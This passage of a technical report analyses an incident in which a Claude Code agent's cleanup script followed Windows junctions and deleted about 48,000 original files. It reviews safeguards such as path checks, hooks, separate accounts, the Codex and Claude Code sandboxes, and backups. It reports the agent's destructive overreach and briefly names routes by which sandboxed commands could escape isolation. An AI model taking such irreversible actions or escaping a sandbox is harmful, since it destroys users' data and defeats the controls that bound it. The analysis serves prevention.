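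The rule applies to the shell command, not to a script that the command starts. The command `python rebuild_mirror.py` contains neither `rm -rf` nor a variable, and the deletions happen inside Python. The rule would also not cover a direct command such as `rm -rf /c/mirror`, which has no variable to resolve.

### Checking where each path leads

A dry run goes through the same steps as the real script but deletes nothing. It has to show resolved paths to be useful here, because an ordinary list would have contained 55,550 paths that all appeared to be in the mirror. Nobody would read that many lines, so the script should also count the files outside:

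```
root = C:\mirror
if root is a link:
    stop
for each file the script would delete:
    add 1 to total
    real = resolved path of the file
    if real is not inside root:
        add 1 to outside
print total and outside
```

If the developer's figures are right, this would have printed a total of 55,550 files, 48,218 of them outside the mirror. The total alone would have been suspicious, since the old mirror had only 7,332 files.

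The test for "inside root" has to compare whole folder names. A simple text comparison would accept `C:\mirror-data\prices.csv` because it begins with `C:\mirror`. The script also has to check that the root isn't a link. If `C:\mirror` were a junction to `C:\live`, a script that resolved both paths would treat every original as being inside the root.

Anthropic has fixed a related mistake in Claude Code. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.217*, a release note from July 2026, describes background sessions that could escape their isolation because Claude Code did not resolve symbolic links in the path of the working folder.

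The script could have run the same test on each file's resolved path immediately before deleting it, and refused to delete any file outside the mirror. This would have saved all the originals even if nobody had read the dry run. `safe_delete` is simpler because it never enters a junction, but testing resolved paths would catch a mistake in `safe_delete`. A cap on deletions would have been cruder. If the script had stopped after 8,000 files, the developer would still have lost between 668 and 8,000 originals, depending on the order of deletion.

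These checks work only if the model includes them in its script. A developer can avoid relying on that by giving the agent a tested deletion script, or by adding a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before an action and that can block it. For example, a hook could run `dir /al /s /b C:\mirror` and block Python scripts while any links remain in the mirror. By default, the action goes ahead if the hook crashes or times out, but on 8 October Anthropic (2026) added an option to block it instead.

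Renaming the old mirror would have been easier than any of these checks:

```
ren C:\mirror mirror-old
```

Claude Code could have renamed the old mirror, built a new one in `C:\mirror`, and left the old one for the developer to delete. Renaming a folder doesn't go through its contents, so it would not have followed the junctions. Windows might have refused the rename if a program had been using the folder, but no files would have been lost. Keeping the old mirror would have taken little extra disk space because the junctions hold no data.

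The old mirror would still be dangerous, because running the September script on `C:\mirror-old` would empty the same folders in `C:\live`. Any junction that led to another folder inside `C:\mirror` would now lead into the new mirror. But the deletion would no longer be part of an automated job, and the developer could check for junctions first.

### A separate Windows account

Windows can protect the originals even from a badly written script, because it checks permissions on the file that a path resolves to. If Claude Code had run under its own Windows account, with permission to read `C:\live` but not to delete anything there, the script would have deleted the mirror's own files but received an "access denied" error for every original. The tests could still have read the data through the junctions, whereas RedirectionGuard would sometimes block those reads.

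The second account alone isn't enough, because on a standard Windows installation any signed-in user can normally change and delete files in a new folder directly under `C:\`. The developer would also have had to remove that permission from `C:\live`. NTFS also lets an account delete a file if that account has the right to delete items in the parent folder, so protecting only the individual files may not prevent deletion.

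### OpenAI's Windows sandbox for Codex

OpenAI automated a similar arrangement for Codex after it found Windows' existing tools unsuitable. One of them, Windows Sandbox, is missing from some editions of Windows (InfoQ, 2026). OpenAI also considered integrity labels, which Windows uses to limit what less trusted programs can change. Giving the project folder a low label would have let every low-integrity program on the computer change it, not just Codex.

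The first version of OpenAI's sandbox added an identity called `sandbox-write` to the commands that Codex runs. According to InfoQ, this identity could write only to the current project folder and any other folders the user had listed. Windows permissions also protected folders containing Git's data.

A later version of the Codex sandbox creates two Windows accounts during setup. *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that commands run under one of these accounts instead of the developer's, so they can reach only the files that setup made available. The Windows firewall blocks network access for one account and allows it for the other.

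OpenAI calls the version with separate accounts the "elevated" sandbox and keeps the earlier one as a fallback. Codex can also run inside WSL2. A Codex code change of 17 September 2026, listed by Navigara, supports a newer Windows sandbox called MXC and refers to the other two sandboxes as "legacy".

If Codex had run the September script in its sandbox with `C:\mirror` as the project folder, Windows should have blocked the deletions in `C:\live`. This assumes that the setup did not follow the junctions when it granted write access to the mirror, because following them would have made the originals writable too.

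If the developer had instead chosen `C:\live` as the project folder, the sandbox would have allowed the script to delete the working files there. The protection for Git's data would then have limited the loss, because Git could have restored every committed file.

The sandbox helps only while it is on, and many of the Codex users who lost whole drives had switched on Full Access.

### Claude Code's sandbox and virtual machines

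Claude Code still had no sandbox for native Windows in December 2026. In its documentation, Anthropic tells Windows users to choose WSL2, a container (an isolated environment for running programs) or a virtual machine. According to Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments, the sandbox on supported systems limits which files commands can reach, including commands run through PowerShell. The user turns it on with `/sandbox`.

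By default, sandboxed commands can write to the folder where the session starts and its subfolders. In WSL2, starting the session in the mirror would therefore have protected the originals, but starting it in a folder that contained both the mirror and the originals would not. WSL2 usually presents Windows junctions to Linux programs as symbolic links, so the `os.walk` loop would probably not have entered them even without a sandbox.

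On WSL2, a Linux command might get around the sandbox by starting a Windows program such as `powershell.exe`, because a deletion script running in Windows would be outside the Linux sandbox. WSL passes the request to Windows through a Unix socket, a channel between programs. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox's socket settings determine whether a sandboxed command can start Windows programs. An earlier Anthropic guide stated that sandboxed commands could not do so at all.

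Wharton, a US business school, advises Claude Code users to keep their projects in the Linux home folder. It warns that Windows drives, which appear under `/mnt/c/` and similar paths, can cause errors. Moving the whole project to the Linux home folder would also have removed the junctions, because Linux file systems don't have them. But the move may not have been practical if the developer's options software needed Windows.

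Developers also need to know whether the sandbox has started. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Anthropic's release notes, describes a change in version 2.1.328, first listed on 19 November. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code now refuses the next sandboxed Bash command and reports that the sandbox is off for the session. The `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit instead.

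A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own disk. A junction inside it can lead only to folders on that machine, so the script could not have followed one to the developer's real disk. The project's data would have to be available inside the machine, though. The developer could copy it there, which takes up the space that junctions save, or share the original folder as read-only. Sharing the folder with write access would put the original files at risk again.

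### Checkpoints and backups

Claude Code saves checkpoints of files before it edits them, and the command `/rewind` restores them. It can undo changes made with Claude Code's own file-editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands. On 22 October, Anthropic changed `/rewind` so that it no longer restores edits made with `sed -i`, a command that changes text in a file. It now treats them "like other Bash edits".

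A script started from the shell has the same limitation. Claude Code never edited most of the 48,218 files, so it would have had no saved versions of them. Checkpoints might have restored some of the code from the first ten jobs, but Claude Code had been told to edit copies in those jobs.

The rewind feature has also deleted files by mistake. According to Releasebot, version 2.1.331, from 24 November, fixed a bug in which a rewind deleted files after a failed restore. Version 2.1.333, first listed on 1 December, fixed another in which `/rewind` deleted a file that had been temporarily missing.

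With an offline backup, such as a copy on an external disk unplugged after use, the developer could have restored everything up to the date of the copy, though the backup would not have prevented the deletion. The restored files would have included the Git history and data files that Git didn't track, which a Git remote would not have contained.

A backup disk has to be unplugged because a script could reach a connected one through a junction. A folder that synchronises with an online service is also risky as the only backup, because the service may copy the deletions. Many services keep deleted files for a limited time, so the files could still be recoverable.

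### Changes to Claude Code since September

Anthropic has changed several of Claude Code's rules on deletion and permissions since the September case. The November dates are when Releasebot first listed the releases.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 23 September | In auto mode, or with permission checks switched off, Claude Code denies a dangerous `rm` command if nobody answers its warning within two minutes |
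| 28 September | Terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode unless the user has configured another mode |
| 30 September | When a user removes a worktree on exit, Claude Code first stops the programs it started there, which could block the removal on Windows |
| 1 October | If a shell command would write outside the project through a symbolic link stored in the repository, Claude Code shows the destination and waits for a person |
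| 22 October | With permission checks switched off, the desktop app and VS Code deny dangerous `rm` and `rmdir` commands immediately |
| 30 October | A new optional setting stops Claude's file-editing tools from writing outside the working folders |
| 20 November | Auto mode no longer asks for manual approval to remove a symbolic link that leads outside the working folder |
| 21 November | More `rm` commands aimed at the root, the home folder, a top-level folder or the working folder need approval |

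None of these entries mentions junctions, and Anthropic doesn't connect them to the September case. The 23 September change probably came about a day after the developer posted on Reddit, but Anthropic says a denied command now comes back with a hint for rewriting it so that sessions without a person present can continue. Anthropic gives the same reason for the 22 October change.

The changes also don't make Claude Code check each deletion inside a running script. The October setting for file-editing tools comes closest to protecting files outside the project, but scripts don't use those tools. The November rule could apply if Claude ran `rm -rf /c/mirror` directly, since `C:\mirror` is a top-level folder. Even then, a developer who wanted to replace the mirror would probably approve the command.

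The change of 20 November makes sense because removing a link is safe, unlike deleting files through it.

The new default of 28 September matters more for a future case like this one, because the classifier now judges most commands for users who have not chosen a permission mode. Fatigue doesn't affect how the classifier reads scripts, but it may have less information than the developer about which files are valuable and where the junctions lead.

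On 1 October Anthropic also added an optional second agent called "You should know", which watches a session and points out things that the user or Claude might miss. It might notice that a cleanup script doesn't check for links, but it would have to raise the problem before the script starts.
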